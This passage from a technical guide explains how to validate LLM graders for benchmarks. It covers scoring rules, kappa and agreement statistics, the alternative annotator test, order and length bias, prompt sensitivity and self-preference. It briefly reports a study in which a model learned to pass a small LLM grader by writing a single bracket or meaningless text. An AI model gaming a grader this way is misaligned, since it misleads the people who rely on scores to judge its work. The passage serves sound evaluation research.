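| HLE-Physics | 51% | 90% | 93% |

Better grading therefore accounts for most of the gain on the two benchmarks graded by rules, and dropping questions accounts for most of it on the other two. The exact split depends on which change is made first. Correcting the grading before dropping questions would add 48 points on PRISM-Physics instead of 65. The calculation also assumes that every answer the original graders passed was correct.

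On CMT-Benchmark, the grader was the same before and after, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 26-point gain came from changes to the questions and reference answers. The cause of the gain on CritPt is less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 32.3%, but it scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges before any questions were repaired. The repairs then added only about 5 points. Leaving out 14 challenges cannot explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed all of them. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which could include faults in the official grading or reference answers, or differences in how the model was run. Anthropic separately corrected 31 CritPt problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on that version.

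The figure of 148 out of 152 covers only failures, so it is not an error rate for these benchmarks. Benchmark or grader errors led to a failure on 49% of the 300 questions across the three benchmarks. That share was 74% on PRISM-Physics and 21% on UGPhysics. A weaker model would make more real mistakes, so the same faulty questions and grading would account for a smaller share of its failures.

The audit also did not review the answers that the original graders passed, so it could not detect wrong answers that got through. This affects the corrected scores too, because dropping faulty questions from the failures alone can only raise the pass rate, although Ansari and colleagues note that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly. LLM graders may also pass wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small graders were wrong answers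 marked as correct.

Benchmark errors are common outside physics too. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised a set of olympiad-level maths problems by hand and edited 647 of them, or 14.6%. Such errors can also favour particular models. In Sánchez's audit, one reference answer required a detail that the question had not asked for. Only answers that happened to include it passed, and all of those answers came from three of the six companies tested.

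### What happens when a program cannot read the answer

A scoring program also needs a rule for responses in which it finds no answer. Hasan and Lwowski examined this rule in the official code of eight benchmarks that ask questions about images. They collected responses from five open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, then scored the same responses in different ways.

Three of the benchmarks choose the option whose spelling is closest to the response, two choose an option at random, and one defaults to "yes". When asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's program matched this to "Yes" and counted it as correct.

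On MMAD, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% under this rule and 52.2% when unreadable responses counted as wrong, a gain of 22 points. Pixtral-12B gained 21 points. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change.

PMC-VQA, a benchmark of medical images, uses a similar rule but applies it even when the program has already found a clear answer. On 153 of 600 questions, the rule replaced a correct answer from Llama with a different option. The official program lowered Llama's score by 19 points and raised Pixtral's by about 7.5. Llama gained 22 points from a different benchmark's program, but Hasan and Lwowski mistakenly report this gain and the 19-point loss as the same scorer's effects on two different models.

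Counting every unreadable response as wrong also produces some errors. People read 110 such responses from MMAD and found that 17% gave the correct answer in words, which a program looking for a letter would miss. The closest-spelling rule marked 72% of the responses as correct, although the model had chosen an option in only 23%. MathVista, another of the eight benchmarks, first uses a language model to extract the answer, which reduced the unearned gain from 10 points to 0.9.

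These results come from small, compressed models, and changing only the rule for unreadable responses did not reliably change their ranking. Leading models are more likely to follow the requested format, so the effect on their scores is probably much smaller.

### When to use a rule, a model or both

A rule works well when the task fixes the form of the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, two LLM graders each agreed with a strict program on 98.2% of the outcomes it could read. A rule is also preferable when a program can test the result directly. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop, which is much easier than comparing the drawing with a reference answer. Rules are also safer when a model trains against the grader. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a model learned to pass a small LLM grader by writing a single bracket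 or long stretches of meaningless text.

An LLM grader is the better choice when a question has one correct answer that people can word in many ways, such as a name, a quantity with units or a short explanation. The grader should have the reference answer, especially for questions it could not solve itself.

If a rule's passes are reliable but its failures are not, developers can send only the failures to an LLM grader. On the hardest maths dataset that Huang and colleagues tested, adding a small model trained for grading raised the share of correct answers passed from 88% to 98%. The share of passes that were correct fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. General-purpose models did worse, even those more than four times larger. The general-purpose model that recovered the most wrongly failed answers recovered 59% of them, and about a fifth of the answers it passed were wrong.

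Developers should therefore check by hand some of the verdicts that an automated second grading reverses. Sánchez reviewed 34 cases in which such a grading had changed a fail to a pass, and judged four of the passes too lenient.

Regrading only the answers that the rule failed can only add passes, so it does not help when the rule passes wrong answers, as MMAD's does. In that case, a language model can extract the answer, and a program can then compare it with the reference answer.

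## Comparing the grader with human labels

The most direct way to check an LLM grader is to have people score some of the same answers. Researchers draw a sample, have several qualified people label it without seeing the grader's verdicts, measure how well these people agree with each other, and then compare the grader's verdicts with their labels. The calculations can be done in a spreadsheet. Labeling takes most of the effort, and most mistakes come from the choice of sample or statistic.

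### Drawing and labelling the sample

A random sample often contains too few of the answers that are most useful for checking the grader. If a system gets 95% of questions right, 100 random answers include about five wrong ones, which is too few to estimate specificity. A stratified sample instead takes a set number of answers from each group, with answers grouped, for example, by the grader's verdict, the system under test and the type of question.

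The developer then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a grader passed 900 of 1,000 answers and failed 100, and people check 50 of each. They reject 5 of the 50 passes and accept 10 of the 50 failures.

| | Sample as drawn | Weighted to all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 98% |
| Specificity | 89% | 47% |

Each pass in the sample represents 18 answers, and each failure represents two. The 5 wrong answers that the grader passed therefore represent 90, and the 40 that it rightly failed represent 80. The grader catches fewer than half of the wrong answers (80 of 170), although the unweighted rate is almost nine in ten (40 of 45).

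Human raters need to be able to do the task themselves. To validate three LLM graders of maths answers, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in maths and reading. The sample had only 40 questions, ten from each of four situations the study compared.

Raters should also work blind and independently. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the experts received the same prompt as the LLM grader and saw neither its labels nor each other's. In the MT-Bench study, by contrast, GPT-4's reasoning could sway the voters. Hiding which system wrote each answer also helps. If the developer uses the labels to improve the grader's prompt, the final check needs new answers, because the revised prompt may work well only on the old ones.

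### Cohen's kappa

The formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two raters actually agree. The other term, p_e, is the share on which they would agree by luck if they kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently.

Suppose people judge 90 of 100 answers correct, and a grader passes all 100. The two agree on 90 answers, so p_o is 0.90. The chance that both pass an answer is 0.90 × 1.00, and the chance that both fail it is 0.10 × 0, so p_e is also 0.90. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or zero.

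Kappa also depends on the answers in the sample. In the table, the grader from the first section, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, grades three systems.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74% | 0.42 |
| 60 | 82% | 0.62 |
| 90 | 88% | 0.47 |

The grader's error rates are the same in every row of the table, but kappa rises and then falls. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore argues against using kappa to choose between graders. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 80% in every row, and would be 50% for a grader that passes everything. The paper adds that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true label is known. This argument is good for factual answers but weaker where the labels are opinions.

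Kappa can also be very low when nearly all labels are the same, even if agreement is high. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because the paper's validation sets are deliberately unbalanced. In one of them, annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items. The paper instead reports raw agreement and two statistics that estimate chance agreement differently, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. But both can be high for a grader that never catches a wrong answer. For the grader that passes all 100 answers, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. It is safest to publish the number of correct answers passed, correct answers failed, wrong answers passed and wrong answers failed, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from those four counts.

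For more than two raters, or for scores on a scale, Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job. It also copes with missing labels.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026 from 21 graders made by nine companies. The graders compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human preference, JudgeBench has 350 labelled by objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers switched off or limited the graders' built-in reasoning where they could, so the graders might do better with it fully on.

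RewardBench's standard loading script always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label never varies. Kappa is then zero for every grader, however accurate, because observed and chance agreement both equal the share of the grader's verdicts that favour the first answer. When the researchers randomised the order, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

The table shows nine of the 21 graders, with each one's rank by kappa in brackets. The last three columns are for MT-Bench. Position lean is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%, and the flip rate is the share of pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

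| Grader | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Position lean | Flip rate | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) | 0.4 | 3.8% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) | 9.4 | 8.8% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) | 5.7 | 7.7% | 0.95 |
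| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) | 8.3 | 11.4% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.44 (13) | 0.63 (8) | 0.89 (2) | 0.8 | 7.4% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 (14) | 0.58 (12) | 0.82 (13) | 12.5 | 12.2% | 0.99 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) | 2.0 | 18.1% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.62 (21) | 19.2 | 18.9% | 0.99 |

Eleven of the 21 graders changed rank by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, a difference of 15 places, though the paper's abstract gives 14. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark. The paper says Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but its table ranks that model fourth on RewardBench.

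Some of this movement is noise. All 21 MT-Bench kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51, and neighbours differ by less than 0.01 on average. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so ranks in the middle of this list are unreliable. JudgeBench kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, a spread too large to be noise even with only 350 pairs.

The figures for position bias are harder to interpret. If a grader never declares a tie, its lean can be at most half its flip rate, because each position wins once when the verdicts on a pair are consistent. Qwen 3 8B's lean of 19 points is about twice that limit. This could be because the calculation counted ties as losses for the first answer, which would overstate the bias. The flip rate doesn't have this problem. Swapping the answers changed almost a fifth of Qwen's verdicts. Minimax M2.7 flipped about as often but hardly leaned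 either way. It was also the least repeatable grader on MT-Bench, so some of its flips are probably random.

Most graders had higher flip rates on harder comparisons. Across the 17 graders with these measurements, the average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, while average repeatability fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. The flip rate rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell to about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A test on easy pairs can therefore miss much of a weaker grader's sensitivity to order.

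Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a grader's verdict and the difference in length between the answers (below 0.011 for every grader). They used a single prompt for pairwise grading and warn against assuming the same result for other rubrics. A correlation also can't separate a bias toward longer answers from a real difference in quality. Padding an answer and regrading it would be a more direct test.

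The study ends with a validation protocol of five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position lean.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times at temperature 0, with stored responses switched off.
4. Test the grader on at least two benchmarks, one labelled by preference and one by correctness.
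5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that the position lean is below 10 points before calling the grader reliable.

These steps take little work because they use public benchmarks that already have labels. They therefore test a model's general ability as a grader, not how well a particular grader configuration works on the benchmark it will score. Someone who grades medical advice against a rubric could follow all five steps without labelling any medical advice. Steps 2 and 5 apply only to pairwise grading.

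### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every grader. They conclude that a grader with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. They put the chance level at about one third because there are three labels (first answer, second answer, tie).

An agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48 are inconsistent for three roughly balanced labels. Chance agreement would be about one third, which gives a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71.

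The two figures differ because they cover different comparisons. The 85% excludes every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to cover all three labels. If the chance level is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties included.

| Comparisons | Agreement | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without human ties | 85% | about 50% | 0.70 |
| All | about 65% | about 33% | 0.48 |

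Agreement also drops in the 2023 figures from Zheng and colleagues, from 85% without ties to 66% with them. LLM graders may contribute to this drop by rarely declaring ties, because nearly every human tie then counts as a disagreement. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions.

About half of the 37-point gap comes from putting the ties back, and the other half comes from correcting for chance. The full gap therefore overstates how much chance inflates agreement.

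On the other two benchmarks, one answer is always labelled as better, so chance agreement is about one half. Kappa is then roughly twice the agreement rate minus one, and the gap between agreement and kappa roughly equals the grader's error rate. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of the RewardBench labels, and its kappa was 6 points lower. The average gap is 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, mainly because the graders made more errors on JudgeBench. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper says they raise it.

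A kappa of 0.48 is also about as high as human experts reach on this task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) analysed 120 MT-Bench comparisons labelled by experts. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (which allows more than two raters) of 0.49. The low kappa therefore reflects the task as much as the graders. Kappa is still worth reporting, as long as it is calculated on the same items as the agreement figure next to it.

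### How agreement varies with the task

A grader's agreement with human labels on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) built JUDGE-BENCH (a different benchmark from JudgeBench) from 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-labelled items. They gave 11 language models the human raters' instructions, where available, and compared the models' labels with the human ones.

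GPT-4o's average kappa was only 0.28, but the average hides a wide range. Its kappa was 0.84 for judging which of two answers followed an instruction better, and −0.24 for the safety of conversations in one dataset, which is worse than chance. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single human rater agreed with the combined human labels, which gives each score a standard for comparison:

| Task | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
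|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Categorical labels for chat about a topic (kappa) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (kappa) | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of generated recipes (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The models are from 2024, so the individual scores are out of date, but two patterns still matter for planning a check. For ratings on a scale, all models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, so comparing a grader with non-experts may make it look better than it is. The models also agreed more closely with people about human-written text than about machine-written text, which is what graders score in benchmarks. A developer should therefore draw the sample from the outputs the grader will score.

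### A well-reported validation

In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data. They wrote 1,350 prompts, some openly improper, some disguised and some harmless, and collected 21,600 responses from 16 models. Two LLM graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, classified each response as a refusal or as compliance.

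Three people independently labelled a stratified sample of 1,000 responses. The paper reports these kappas:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 0.852 to 0.894 |
| GPT-5.5 and the human consensus | 0.857 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the human consensus | 0.868 |
| One grader and one human annotator | 0.804 to 0.922 |
| The two graders, on 20,548 responses | 0.942 |

A kappa of 0.857 is close to the level of agreement between human annotators here, though it would be disappointing if they had agreed almost perfectly. The comparisons with individual annotators are the fairest, because a consensus label is easier to agree with than one person's label. In those comparisons, agreement between the grader and at least one annotator was slightly lower than the lowest agreement between two humans.

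Meguimtsop and colleagues also checked for self-preference by comparing how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. GPT-5.5 recorded refusals about 1 percentage point more often than Claude for OpenAI's models, and 0.1 points more often for Anthropic's. These differences are far too small to affect the main finding, that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most disguised requests. Claude's verdicts agreed slightly better with people's, but they chose GPT-5.5 as the main grader because it returned a usable verdict for 99.5% of responses, compared with 95.5% for Claude.

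The two graders agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, which suggests that they share some errors. The main text reports one kappa per grader, covering all types of prompt. The most disguised requests are probably the hardest to grade, so a separate kappa for them would support the 71.7% figure more directly.

### The alternative annotator test

A kappa does not tell a developer whether the grader is good enough to use. Calderon and colleagues propose a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It asks whether the grader is as good a choice as one more human rater, given that it costs much less. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

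1. Leave out one person. For each item, compare how closely this person and the grader each match the remaining people.
2. Count the share of items on which the grader matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the grader. Items on which they match equally well count in both shares.
3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin, which reflects the higher cost of human labels. If so, the grader wins against this person.
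4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the grader does at least as well as Anna on 80 of 100 items, and Anna does at least as well as the grader on 85. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the grader's 5-point gap is within the margin, but the result is not significant (p ≈ 0.20), so the grader does not win. With a margin of 20 points, it wins (p < 0.01). The developer should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results.

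Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. That count favors the models, because the best of many combinations can pass partly by luck. A developer who picks a grader this way should test it again on new items.

The test requires the same people to label all or most of the items, which is often impractical with crowdworkers or busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet this requirement. Its version needs only three labels per item, and different people can label different items. It repeatedly draws items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the grader's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The grader passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less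 than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the graders that were more accurate than the simulated people passed this test, and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones did. On photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

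Omar and colleagues then applied the test to 18 current and older models. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each pairing, they passed in 95 (47%). Results depended most on the task. Every grader passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one about persuasion. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

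A grader that passes either test gives labels similar to those of a particular group of people, but those people may be wrong. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models can agree because they share a bias. Neither test checks whether the grader favours one company's models.

### When people disagree

Agreement between raters can be low because some raters are careless or lack the necessary knowledge, because the rubric is unclear, or because an item has more than one defensible answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that even items about factuality and physical safety can have more than one defensible answer, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. Reading the disputed items usually reveals the cause. If the rubric is at fault, the developer should rewrite it and have people label a new sample, since no grader can reliably apply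 a rule that people read in different ways.

Combining raters' labels into one does not remove their disagreement. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both experts flagged it. Under this rule, if a grader flags an error that only one expert noticed, it counts as a false alarm, even if that expert was right. Raters can discuss disputed questions of fact and check sources before settling on a label, but it is better to keep the individual labels for matters of taste.

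The model and the human raters also have to be compared against the same kind of reference. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* re-analysed readability ratings of 124 pieces of code. Mistral Large's agreement with the median of nine raters was 0.28 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.23, so the model seemed better than a person. But when the paper compared each person with the median of the other eight, human agreement rose to 0.40, above the model's 0.28.

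Splitting the items by how much people agree shows where the grader fails. In the same study, six people rated how well 400 notes by programmers explained the reasons for a change to their code. People disagreed by at least two points on a five-point scale for half of the notes. On these notes, GPT-4 agreed with the median about as well as a single rater did (alpha of 0.63 against 0.57, not a significant difference). On notes where all six people gave the same score, its alpha was only 0.58. This is partly because the scores on these notes are lopsided, which lowers alpha as it does kappa. But a grader is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with all the raters than when it agrees with some of them and not others. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older graders in this study.

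Validating a grader against human labels is of little use when the human labellers rarely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found that a grader giving random labels could pass their test when human agreement was below 0.1, because the test permits a larger loss when humans disagree more. They recommend using it only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that, with agreement of 0.12 for images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for speech. A benchmark that ranks systems by such preferences needs clearer criteria or many more votes per item before anyone can tell whether its grader is accurate.

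If human labelers disagree because they belong to groups with different views, a grader can pass the test overall but fit the smaller group poorly. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a grader that followed the larger group's views usually passed. For topics such as offensive language, they suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per item from each group.

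## Testing whether the grader responds to things it should ignore

Comparing a grader with human labels shows how often it is wrong, but often not why. In another set of checks, which needs no labels, the developer changes something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, and counts how many verdicts change. These checks can reveal faults but cannot show that a grader is accurate, because a grader that gives every answer the same score would pass nearly all of them.

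| Check | What changes | What stays fixed | What to compute | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Everything, including the model version | Share of verdicts that differ between runs | Scores move by as much as the gaps between models |
| Order | Position of the two answers | Answers, prompt, grader | Share of pairs where the winner changes | More changes than on a plain repeat |
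| Length and layout | Padding, headings, bullet points | Content, prompt, grader | Change in score or win rate | Padded or reformatted answers do better |
| Prompt wording | Phrasing of the instructions | Criteria, answers, grader | Changed verdicts beyond those on a repeat | Clearly more than zero |
| Model family | The grading model | Answers and prompt | Rankings and scores for each family | Graders favour their own families |

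### Repeating the same input

Repeating the same grading run comes first because random variation also affects every later check. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this variation on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and maths prompts. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini in both orders, with a fixed model version and a temperature of 0, which is meant to remove randomness. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed result (win, tie or loss) from one run to another.

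The score barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose results changed between the first two runs, 56 moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against it. A single run may therefore be enough to compare two models overall, but not to decide which individual answers failed. Even a small change in score can alter a model's rank when many models have similar scores. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in the three runs.

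Graders differ widely in how repeatable they are. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four graders ten times each at temperature 0 on one cloud platform. On an older version of Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One likely cause is that providers process requests in batches, which can change how the hardware rounds numbers, but Ayyagari did not test this.

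Papers also define flips differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of runs)

If a grader prefers the same answer in 43 of 50 runs, its flip rate is 14%, but the chance that two of its runs disagree is 24% (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Yorke's 21.2% is the chance that two runs disagree.

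Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, because most of the flips came from a minority of tasks. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and randomised their order between runs, so some flips reflect position bias. These runs used a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

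Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces this variation. On average, Yagubyan needed 11 runs for a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs. For the 15 least stable tasks, even 50 runs were not enough. Calling such a comparison a tie makes more sense than rerunning it.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but reruns cannot make up for a benchmark with too few prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to distinguish from chance, mainly because there were so few prompts.

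### Swapping the order of the answers

For pairwise grading, the developer shows the grader each pair of answers in both orders and counts how often the winner changes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open-weight graders and 9,312 verdicts. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs overall, with rates from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2.

Random variation alone is unlikely to explain a rate above 50%. Suppose a grader picks one of the answers with probability p each time, regardless of position. Its two verdicts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the grader instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, its verdicts differ with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's 78.8% fits a grader that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

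A rate below 50% could come from the order of the answers or from random variation, so the developer should compare it with the rate when the test is repeated in the same order. If 10% of winners change on a repeat and 30% change on a swap, order has a clear effect. The four graders are versions of 2024 models. Norman and colleagues tested newer graders, and the best of them changed only about 2% to 4% of verdicts.

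Averaging the verdicts from the two orders stops position bias from favouring either model. But a pair whose winner changes with the order then counts as a tie, so the grader's real preference is lost. With a grader like Gemma, nearly four fifths of pairs would become ties, and good and bad models would look much more alike than they are.

### Changing length and layout

To test for length bias, the developer can pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says, then have the grader compare the original and the padded version separately with the same competing answer. To test for layout bias, the developer can turn bullet points into prose or remove headings and bold type. The padded or reformatted version should win about as often as the original. Software can make these edits in bulk, but someone should read a sample to check that the content has not changed.

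The rubric determines whether length should matter. Arena-Hard's standard prompt lists concision among the qualities the grader should consider, so a padded answer should do slightly worse. If a rubric covers only correctness, padding should make no difference.

Developers need to run this check on each grader they use, because length bias varies between graders. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of four graders, while Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts in any of theirs. The quality being graded matters too. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM graders' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Length is relevant to verbosity, but people evidently also considered whether the extra words were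 useful.

### Rewording the grader's prompt

Some verdicts change even when the same prompt is rerun, so the developer has to subtract those changes from the ones that follow a new prompt. Yorke ran each version of the prompt at least twice, measured how often outcomes changed between runs, and subtracted the average for the two versions. When GPT-4.1 had to return only a verdict, without reasoning first, 41.6% of outcomes differed from those with the standard version. Rerunning changed 21.2% of outcomes with the standard version and 5.6% with the new one, an average of 13.4%. The prompt change therefore accounts for about 28 percentage points of the difference.

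| Change to the standard prompt | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Beyond reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy before other criteria | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Return only the verdict | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

Not all of these changes are errors. The accuracy version changes what the grader should value, so some verdicts should change, even though the overall score hardly does. The verdict-only version also left out other instructions, such as the one to write a reference answer first. Its verdicts were much more repeatable than the standard version's, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Choosing a prompt only for repeatability can therefore produce a grader that is worse at telling answers apart.

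Yagubyan tested two prompts meant to be equivalent, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. One prompt also included step-by-step instructions, so the wording was not the only difference.

A short addition to the prompt can do much more damage. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used LLM graders to mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The default prompt described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The researchers replaced this description with a preamble in which they called the grader "HARSH", told it to give flawed work the minimum defensible score, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

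With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Replacing "HARSH" with "FAIR" or "RIGOROUS" changed the average error by only about one to two points, so the tone did not cause the errors. In tests on three models, either of the other two sentences could cause large errors on its own.

The models were partly following a bad instruction, which contradicted the rubric in the same prompt by ruling out the partial credit that the rubric awarded. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zero marks came with an explanation that listed partial credit. The conflict affected closed models less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.5 to 5.2.

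On a second, machine-learning exam, the same preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and seven better. Most of the models had marked this exam too generously, so the preamble offset an existing error. A developer who tested only the second exam might have concluded that the preamble improved a grader. It is therefore worth testing a prompt on more than one task and checking whether the marks are mostly too high or too low, as well as how far off they are.

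Training can also reduce this sensitivity. After Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 marked examples from the two exams, harsh preambles changed the models' average error by at most 0.32 points.

### Comparing graders from different model families

The last check replaces the grading model and keeps the answers and prompt the same. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score changed by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as when GPT-4.1 graded the same answers again. Agreement between the two graders was 0.44, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4.1's agreement with its own reruns was only 0.76, which is a fairer standard for comparison than perfect agreement.

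Rankings can change as well. In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet graders ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although a length limit that cut off some answers may have affected these figures. Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings that most people would expect, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every grader.

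Disagreement between graders shows which answers are most worth giving to human raters, but it does not by itself show which grader is wrong. A sample chosen this way will also miss errors that the graders share.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A grader that often picks its own model's answers may be biased, or those answers may be better. Awuni and colleagues show how much the difference matters in a study where four graders compared answers from the same four model families, but no grader judged its own answers. A family's support is its average result, counting a win as 100%, a tie as 50% and a loss as 0%.

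| Family | Support from its own grader | That grader's support for other families | Apparent bias | Support from the other three graders | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16 points | 54.4% | +8 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | +6 | 50.9% | +3 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | +6 | 45.9% | +8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 0 | 42.1% | +8 |

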